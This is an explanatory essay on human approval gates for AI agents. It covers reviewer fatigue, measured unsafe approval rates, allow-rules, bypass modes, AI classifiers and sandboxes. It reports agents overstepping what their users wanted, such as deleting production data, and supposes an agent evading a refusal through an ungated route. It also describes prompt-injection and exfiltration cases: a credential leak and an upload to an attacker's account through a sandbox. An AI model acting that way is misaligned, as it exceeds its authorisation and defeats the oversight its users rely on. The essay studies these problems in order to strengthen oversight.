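# Whether human approval gates make AI agents safe, and what success criteria, plans, reports and logs add

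## What an approval gate is and what it must do to keep an agent safe

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent stops until a person approves or refuses what it will do next. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompt the user to approve individual operations while the agent works.

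Approval gates reflect a widely shared view that the risks of automation are manageable as long as a person stays "in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find this view in regulation, industry guidelines and the messages that AI products show their users. They argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that people rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system.

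### How a gate stops an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns the expense to a category and submits it through the company's expense system. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs something from a person. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may realize it doesn't know the limit and ask whether it should look up the expense policy on the shared drive.

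The model produces text, including requests for action, but cannot carry them out itself. The requests go to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes them on, applies permission rules and keeps records. A tool call is one such request with its exact arguments, such as "submit an expense of €212, category hotel". Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment, the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. Liu places approval gates in the harness, at the layer that determines when a proposed action may become an external one.

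The location matters because a limit in the harness can be an enforced control, which software applies and the agent cannot change. If the employee instead wrote in the agent's instructions that it must never submit an expense without asking, the agent would stop only if it followed the instruction. Wang and colleagues judge relying on such written rules "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because an attacker may have misled the same model that interprets the rule.

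In Anthropic's products, the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. With the receipts, it might read the photographs freely but wait for approval before each submission. Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting it run or blocking it automatically, and the person who decides is the reviewer. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a harness for personal agents, describes software that halts at the tool call, saves it, and shows the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call. The user can approve, refuse or change the call, and after a refusal the agent receives a message that it can take into account. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which only the call under review waits, and the agent may work on other tasks until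 the answer arrives.

### Four forms of human review

Approving each action is only one way for a person to review an agent's work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype from Microsoft in which the user can also approve a plan, intervene during the work and check the finished result.

An employee who approves each action sees every submission, with its amount and category, just before it goes out. The employee judges one specific call at a time, and the call does not run until they decide. The drawback is that a trip with thirty receipts may bring thirty requests.

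Approving a plan means judging a list of intended steps before any of them runs. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a sequence of plain-language instructions that the user can edit and must accept before the agent starts. Anthropic offers a similar Plan Mode in its programming product Claude Code and says it shifts oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy. The employee answers one request instead of thirty, but accepts the plan before anyone knows that the hotel bill exceeds the limit.

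A person can also intervene during the work, by pausing the agent, correcting it or taking over its browser. What the employee watches is a trace, the display of the agent's steps that the system shows to a reviewer. The agent is not waiting for permission here, so the employee prevents harm only by noticing the problem and acting before the harmful step. (The agent's own question about the expense policy is different again. It asks for information, and *SemaClaw* handles such questions separately from requests for permission.)

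Finally, the employee can check the finished result by opening the submitted claims, tracing the agent's steps and asking follow-up questions. By then the claims have already gone to the finance department, so the check helps only with errors that someone can still reverse. It also misses silent defects, which are errors in finished work that the available checks do not reveal. If the agent misreads €148 as €184 on a faded receipt, and the employee compares the claim only with the agent's transcription, the amounts will match.

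These forms are easy to confuse with levels of autonomy. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ranks arrangements by how much the person does, from approving every step to only observing, with possible audits afterwards. Such a ranking doesn't specify what the person reviews or whether the review happens early enough to matter.

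### Safety and accountability

A safeguard serves safety when it prevents harm, and accountability when it helps people establish what happened and ensures that someone answers for it. People tend to expect both from an approval gate, but a gate can provide one without the other.

An execution log records the actions the agent actually carried out, with their arguments, results and times. The harness keeps this log, not the agent. The company can use it to reconstruct how a false claim reached the finance department, but the log alone would not have stopped the claim. An expense system that rejects every claim above €500 prevents large false claims, but without making anyone answerable for them. An approval gate can prevent harm when a person refuses an action, and it puts that person's name on any action they approve. An employee who clicks through thirty requests without reading them is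 still recorded as having approved all thirty submissions, even though the gate has prevented no harm.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature alone does not make oversight effective. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, presents checkpoints for human approval as the way of making humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents, but a checkpoint must also reduce harm. In the framework itself, IMDA goes further and recommends that organisations train their reviewers, audit the approvals and add automated monitoring, because reviewers remain prone to fatigue and over-trust.

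### The argument that approval is enough

The case for relying on a gate is seldom set out in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. The reviewer pays attention and judges well.
2. Every dangerous action reaches the gate.
3. The reviewer sees what matters, and what the reviewer approves is what runs.
4. The reviewer has a standard to judge by.
5. A refusal comes in time to prevent the harm.
6. Therefore, the gate keeps the agent safe.

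If all five premises always held, the conclusion would follow, at least for harm that comes from the agent's actions, so any dispute has to be about the premises. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws a comparable list from philosophy. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power requires that the action reach the gate and that the refusal come in time. Epistemic access covers both seeing what matters and having a standard. Self-control and fitting intentions correspond to the premise that the reviewer is attentive. The match is loose, but it suggests that the five premises are not arbitrary. The paper also says that some settings demand more knowledge or power than others, so the same oversight can be effective in one place and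 not in another.

Reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, until approval becomes a habit, an effect called approval fatigue. Their judgement suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. The reviewer is also usually the user, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so the employee who should scrutinise the expense claim is the person who wants the money back.

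A dangerous action may also never reach a person for approval. Someone may have chosen too loose a permission setting, the agent may have a second route that no gate covers, or the software may treat the action as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found the last two problems when they examined the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the relevant permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. A draft does little damage, but the label implied that the user would decide. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser for which they could set no permissions, and there it took actions without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission elsewhere.

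The premise about what the reviewer sees can fail in two ways. First, the request may omit or misdescribe the part of the action that matters, particularly if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Second, the request may be accurate but differ from the action that runs, as when a claim of €148 at approval becomes €1,480 by submission. *Agent-First Tool API* guards against the second failure by saving the complete call, including its parameters, when the gate stops it, and the harness resumes from that saved copy after approval.

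A reviewer can see accurately everything an agent has done or proposes to do and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Whether the €212 hotel bill is acceptable, for example, depends on a nightly limit that the employee may not know. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether the command is safe depends on how the project is organised, so no list of forbidden commands can settle it. Two kinds of document can supply the missing standard. Success criteria are conditions, written before the work starts, that the result must meet to count as done, such as "every receipt appears exactly once". A scope declaration states what the agent may and may not touch, and could, for instance, limit it to the folder for this trip.

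A refusal is useless once the money has left or the message has gone out, and refusing the final step of a task does not undo the earlier ones. A refusal also has no effect if the agent gets around it, for example by emailing the claim that the employee refused to submit to the finance department through an ungated account. Liu lists the risk that agents may continue to act after reaching an explicit approval boundary.

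### How one weak premise limits the whole

In practice each premise holds to some degree, and a simple formula shows what the shortfalls do together:

*share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach the gate × share of those that the reviewer refuses × share of refusals that take effect*

Three of the premises affect the share of requests deserving refusal that the reviewer refuses, because the reviewer must be attentive, see what matters and have a standard to judge by. The unsafe approval rate is the share of those requests that the reviewer approves. A call that changes after approval counts as one that never reached the gate, because nobody reviewed the version that ran. Gaube and colleagues give a similar account, in which error detection depends on detectable errors, an overseer able to identify them, and interventions that work. The formula also requires that the action reach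 the overseer.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. Ninety reach the gate, the reviewer refuses half of those, and 80% of the refusals take effect:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

The gate stops 36 of the 100 harmful actions. If engineers perfected everything except the reviewer, so that every harmful action reached the gate and every refusal took effect, it would still stop only 50. If the reviewer instead refused 90% of the harmful actions they saw, up from 50%, and the other two shares stayed the same, the gate would stop about 65. But if only 30 of the 100 actions reach the gate, even a flawless reviewer can stop at most 30. Even with all three shares at 90%, the gate stops only about 73.

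The multiplication is exact because each share applies only to the actions that remain from the step before. But changing one share can change the others. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex and too few allow irreversible damage. In the invented case, sending every action to the gate would raise the share that reaches it from 90% to 100%. If the extra requests tired the reviewer so much that they refused 40% of the harmful ones instead of 50%, the gate would stop 32 actions instead of 36.

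The formula counts only the harm that the gate stops, not the harm that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or an automatic check prevents. It also leaves out the downside of refusing harmless actions, so a reviewer who refused everything would score perfectly on refusals even though the receipts would never be filed. Finally, it treats all harmful actions alike. A gate that stops 36 small errors but lets one ruinous payment through may have prevented very little of the harm, so when the stakes differ widely, the sum has to weight each action by the damage it would do.

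## How often people notice a dangerous request

In ordinary use, nobody can tell what share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses, because nobody has marked which ones were harmful. To measure it, researchers have to plant requests they know are dangerous and record the reviewer's answers.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers answered Claude Code's permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

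Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, giving an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%. Anthropic compared this with its "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether a command may run. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

These figures imply that the testers and the classifier both caught the command in 137 cases and both missed it in 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. As a backup to the classifier, human review therefore caught about 5% of the commands it missed.

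The testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

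In the earlier invented example, the reviewer refused half of the harmful requests, and the gate stopped 36 of 100 harmful actions. If the reviewer refused only 13.6% of them, the gate would stop about 10. At 5%, it would stop fewer than 4.

### How far to trust the figure

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger worry is that the testers were not working in their own code, so a wrong approval could not hurt them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of browser warnings, describes two earlier experiments in which the setting affected the results. In one, 53% of all participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In the other, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe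 there or wanted to finish the task. Developers guarding their own projects may well refuse more often than the testers did.

The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on which behaviour. That might have made them more careful than usual, which would have the opposite effect and overstate how often people notice a dangerous request. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the test, and it published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The comparison favours the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier is designed to block destructive and irreversible commands. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The company also conceded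 there that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, built from 128 prompts that leave the scope or risk of the task unclear. Willison (2026), a developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the planted commands.

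Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode. These users were working in their own environments, so the main objection to the experiment doesn't apply. But they also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

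### When people notice more, and when they notice less

People did far better in a much smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or refused 18 actions during an assistant's simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants refused these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time.

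Refusal rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but looks helpful. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the average refusal rate rises to about 68%.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Participants spent an average of less than two and a half minutes in total deciding on just 18 requests, so they had little chance to tire. More than a third of the requests deserved refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many routine prompts. The two experiments also tested different things, since buying an unrequested $25 lounge pass is not very dangerous. Still, Yan's result suggests that 13.6% is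 not a fixed limit of human attention.

People notice far less when the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, but a hidden note in a CV had manipulated the agent's ranking. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and did not have them approve individual actions.

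Among participants who saw only a notice at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% when an alert interrupted the work at a suspicious output. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the ranking of the three warnings is less certain than the finding that all three rates were low. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants had said that they often check an AI's work, and about as many were confident that they could spot problems. One participant showed a mild and reasonable-sounding form of automation bias, looking only for small mistakes because "I trust the AI to get the logic right".

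People may miss defects even when they check diligently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but still missed silent defects.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little by itself

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier article gave 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve.

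Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. An attentive reviewer refuses all 5, and also refuses 25 harmless ones because they would waste time or take the wrong approach. An inattentive reviewer approves all 5 dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones on a whim. Both approve 970 requests, or 97%, but the unsafe approval rate is zero for the first reviewer and 100% for the second.

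The approval rate mostly reflects how many requests are harmless, so the planted command is much better evidence of whether people notice a dangerous one. The rate could also rise either because reviewers are tiring or because the agent is making better requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which is some evidence that they can be critical when a request seems worth the effort.

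### Switching the prompts off

Many Claude Code users avoid approval prompts by writing allow-rules, which are saved settings that let matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow and sensible, but Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules that amount to nearly the same thing. For example, a rule that allows every command that starts Python lets an agent write and run any Python program.

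Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which turns off all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in it, and 62% of users have at some point used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Bypass mode changes a different part of the formula, the share of actions that reach the gate. A tired reviewer refuses fewer of the harmful requests they see, while a user in bypass mode doesn't see them. Too many prompts can cause both problems, and better attention can fix only the first.

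*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. According to the paper, some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The 80 reports don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

### Earlier research on automation and warnings

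*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operator to monitor the automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also monitor a system poorly when it has worked acceptably for a long time, so supervision gets worse as automation becomes more reliable.

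Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge wrote that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can also approve an agent's request without noticing what they are approving.

Consent dialogs, the boxes that ask software users to agree to something before they continue, give ordinary users a task similar to the operator's. Böhme and Köpsell published a field experiment on these dialogs in 2010. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites it in a proposal to make consent to agents' actions "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Yan cites research showing that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden, and that consent fatigue may make each further prompt less effective.

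In 2012, Android phones showed users an app's permissions, such as the ability to send text messages, for review before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. So even a user who reads a request may not understand it, and an approval gate needs the user to do both. Still, the screens worked for a minority of users. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

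Browser warnings offer the best evidence that people respond to a good warning. Akhawe and Felt measured how users responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during everyday browsing in mid-2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be trying to steal personal details | 9.1% | 18.0% |
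| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings in five of the six cases, all except Chrome's identity warning. Akhawe and Felt consider several explanations for the gap between the browsers, including the look of the warning. By default, Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at each visit, so Chrome users probably saw the same warning more often.

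The study also found signs of fatigue among Chrome users. They clicked through the most common type of identity error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a rarer one, an expired certificate. They also clicked through the common error faster. Requiring extra clicks seemed to do little. Chrome users got past warnings about harmful sites more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox required one.

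Whether people heed a warning may depend most on how often similar warnings have been right. Almost all browser warnings about harmful software were correct, whereas an identity warning often meant only that someone had set up a website badly. Permission prompts in a coding agent are much closer to identity warnings. They appear often and almost always concern something harmless, so users learn that approving is safe. If this is why people stop paying attention, a gate that prompts less often, and mainly about real risks, should lead to better decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because a browser warning advises users to turn back, while a permission prompt usually only requests approval.

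### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Approval fatigue sets in over a session and may go away after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers also decline in a slower and more serious way. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on agents get less practice at the work and understand less of what is going on, which makes them worse at judging whether an agent has done the work properly.

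The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who noted that unused skills deteriorate. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be inexperienced again by the time it fails, which is when the job is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that reports reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking and loss of skill among AI users. They also cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

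The evidence closest to agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), an interview study of how 17 experienced developers oversee software agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They had also become "cognitively distant" from the code they were supposed to review.

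This evidence supports part of the argument. It is well established that unpractised skills fade and that people rely too heavily on automated advice, and the interviews suggest that developers who use agents are at risk of both. But interviews with 17 people cannot show that their ability has declined, and writing an essay with a chatbot differs from reviewing an agent's commands. A direct test would follow reviewers for months and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors over time, even when rested. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more empirical research on such decline. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show whether reviewers' ability declines over months.

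Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop, which they present as conjecture. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward agents for writing requests that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Those requests would make reviewers even less critical, and their approvals would be used in the next round of training. This could happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues show that the parts of the loop are plausible, but not that it has happened in any agent.

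They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. The first reply is stronger. The browser data suggest that people can learn to heed a warning, but also that repeated exposure can teach them to ignore it, so experience with agents could make users either more or less attentive.

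### Remedies for fading attention

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining them. Some are meant to make reviewers think as they decide. For example, reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The interrupting alert in Li and colleagues' experiment gives this approach modest support. Cruder versions may not help, since an extra click that required no thought seemed to change little in the browser study.

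Other proposals are for employers to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long periods of oversight among several reviewers. If fatigue caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment, breaks should help, but the experiment didn't test them. People could also regularly do the underlying work without AI to slow the loss of skill, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. Employers could also prevent people from approving actions they benefit from, for example by having a colleague review the expense claims.

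Employers could also measure reviewers' attention. Reviewers may have stopped reading if their review times fall while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on more complex actions. A stronger test is to plant a known error, called a canary, in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test on 1,053 people. An organisation that ran such tests routinely would learn its own unsafe approval rate, and could offer a break or retraining to reviewers who miss a canary.

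Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measurement has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it. Bainbridge worried that operators who meet too many planted failures will stop trusting the system. Reviewers of agents may need to trust the system a little less, provided that the canaries are rare enough not to add to their fatigue. Most of these remedies also assume an employer with staff to spare. A person who runs an agent alone at home has no colleague to take the next shift, and cannot plant an error without knowing where it is.

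## Which actions should be sent to a person

Reviewers may read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them, but they can't refuse an action that is never sent to them. Sending them every action includes all the dangerous ones, but whether that makes an agent safer depends on how quickly reviewers tire.

### When more approvals make an agent less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled this trade-off with 125 actions a coding agent might propose. Many are deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised deletion command. Turan labelled 42 safe and the other 83 dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. Fixed rules and an AI model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold sent the reviewer more actions.

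The simulated reviewer is a formula. It has a capacity, *C*, which is the number of requests it can handle before it begins to tire. After *n* reviews, its chance of catching a dangerous request is:

*r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Up to its capacity, the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers its reliability by 0.02, until it reaches a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives these values:

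| Reviews so far | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 0.2 |

A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low for it to be sent to the reviewer, or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more actions makes the first error rarer and the second more common. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through, or about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of actions, and sending all of them still let more dangerous ones through.

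Under the formula, each extra request sent while the reviewer is tiring lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous request by two percentage points. Suppose the reviewer now catches half of the dangerous requests, and five more are still to come. An extra request would reduce the expected number caught among those five by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Sending it therefore helps only if it is more than 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% likely to be dangerous.

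Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The finding that sending everything is worse depends on that assumption, because a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing every action. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They refused even fewer later, which fits the direction of the curve but doesn't establish its shape. The model is a good reason to doubt that more approvals always mean more safety, but an organisation can't use it to decide how many requests to send.

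Agreeing on which actions are risky is also hard. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but the result suggests that an organisation should decide what needs approval before individual requests arrive.

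### Sorting by reversibility and impact

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. The harness then applies three rules in order:

1. Always deny actions on a list of forbidden ones.
2. Always allow actions on a list of low-risk ones.
3. Ask a person about everything else.

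The order matters because a forbidden action stays forbidden even if it also matches an entry on the allowed list. For the expense agent, the company might forbid deleting past claims, allow reading receipts, and require approval for submitting a claim. An action that nobody foresaw, such as changing the bank account for repayments, would go to a person because it is on neither the forbidden list nor the allowed list.

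*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), matches the level of approval to the risk of the action. An agent may read data without approval, while a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers. If nobody answers in time, the usual fallback is to block the action. AWS also advises using fixed rules, not an AI model alone, to determine the level of risk. A malicious web page that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads the same page to judge the request.

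For routine work, AWS permits standing approvals, which let similar actions run later without a new request. It recommends making each approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command or resource. That limit would rule out the broad allow-rules that many Claude Code users have written.

If only irreversible actions needed approval, requests might be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. A model produced these figures by judging each call in isolation, and the sample overrepresents long tasks with many small steps, such as repeated edits to code. Agents that mostly send emails or make payments would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

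The earlier example of deleting temporary files showed that sorting actions by the wording of a command has limits. Some actions are also harmful only in combination, so a rule that applies to each action separately can allow every step of a harmful sequence.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

An action that can do little damage doesn't need approval. Engineers can therefore reduce the number of requests by limiting the damage the agent can do, without relying on anyone to judge its actions correctly.

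Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a permission prompt only when the agent tries to go outside these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, the agent could send out private files, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

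Narrow permissions apply the same idea to individual tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that people can use an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also change live data. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, a user can let the agent read and edit files in a folder but not delete them.

These limits matter most when the user cannot evaluate a request. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to understand shell commands but doesn't expect this of Cowork users. Someone who doesn't understand a command has no good way to decide whether to approve it, so Anthropic runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.

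A sandbox can also help when the user has been fooled. In an internal security test, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code containing an instruction to send cloud-access credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes help little here, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on access to files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

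Sandboxes fail too, usually because a boundary permits more than its designers realised. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so their address is on the sandbox's approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the sandbox allowed it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the session's own credentials. The upload never reached the approval gate because the agent didn't have to ask before connecting to an approved address. Even a perfect boundary wouldn't stop the agent from ruining the files inside it.

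### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Agents in a sandbox sometimes ask to act outside it, and AI developers increasingly use another AI model to decide whether to let them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a feature called Auto-review, in which an AI reviewer decides these requests for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates an action only when Codex asks to cross a boundary.

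Claude Code's auto mode treats tool calls in three ways. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because developers can normally inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, which would otherwise let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

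The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of overreaching actions that were missed from 6.6% to the 17% reported earlier, which Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer needless interruptions.

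The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, which is a good reason to ask them when an action is dangerous and its authorisation is unclear.

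When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the session ends instead. The classifier is also meant to never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To allow one of these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

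Letting all project edits through unchecked is a serious weakness. In the test by Ji and colleagues, published in April 2026, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, many of which were file edits that never reached the classifier. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but it still can't block edits that aren't sent to it.

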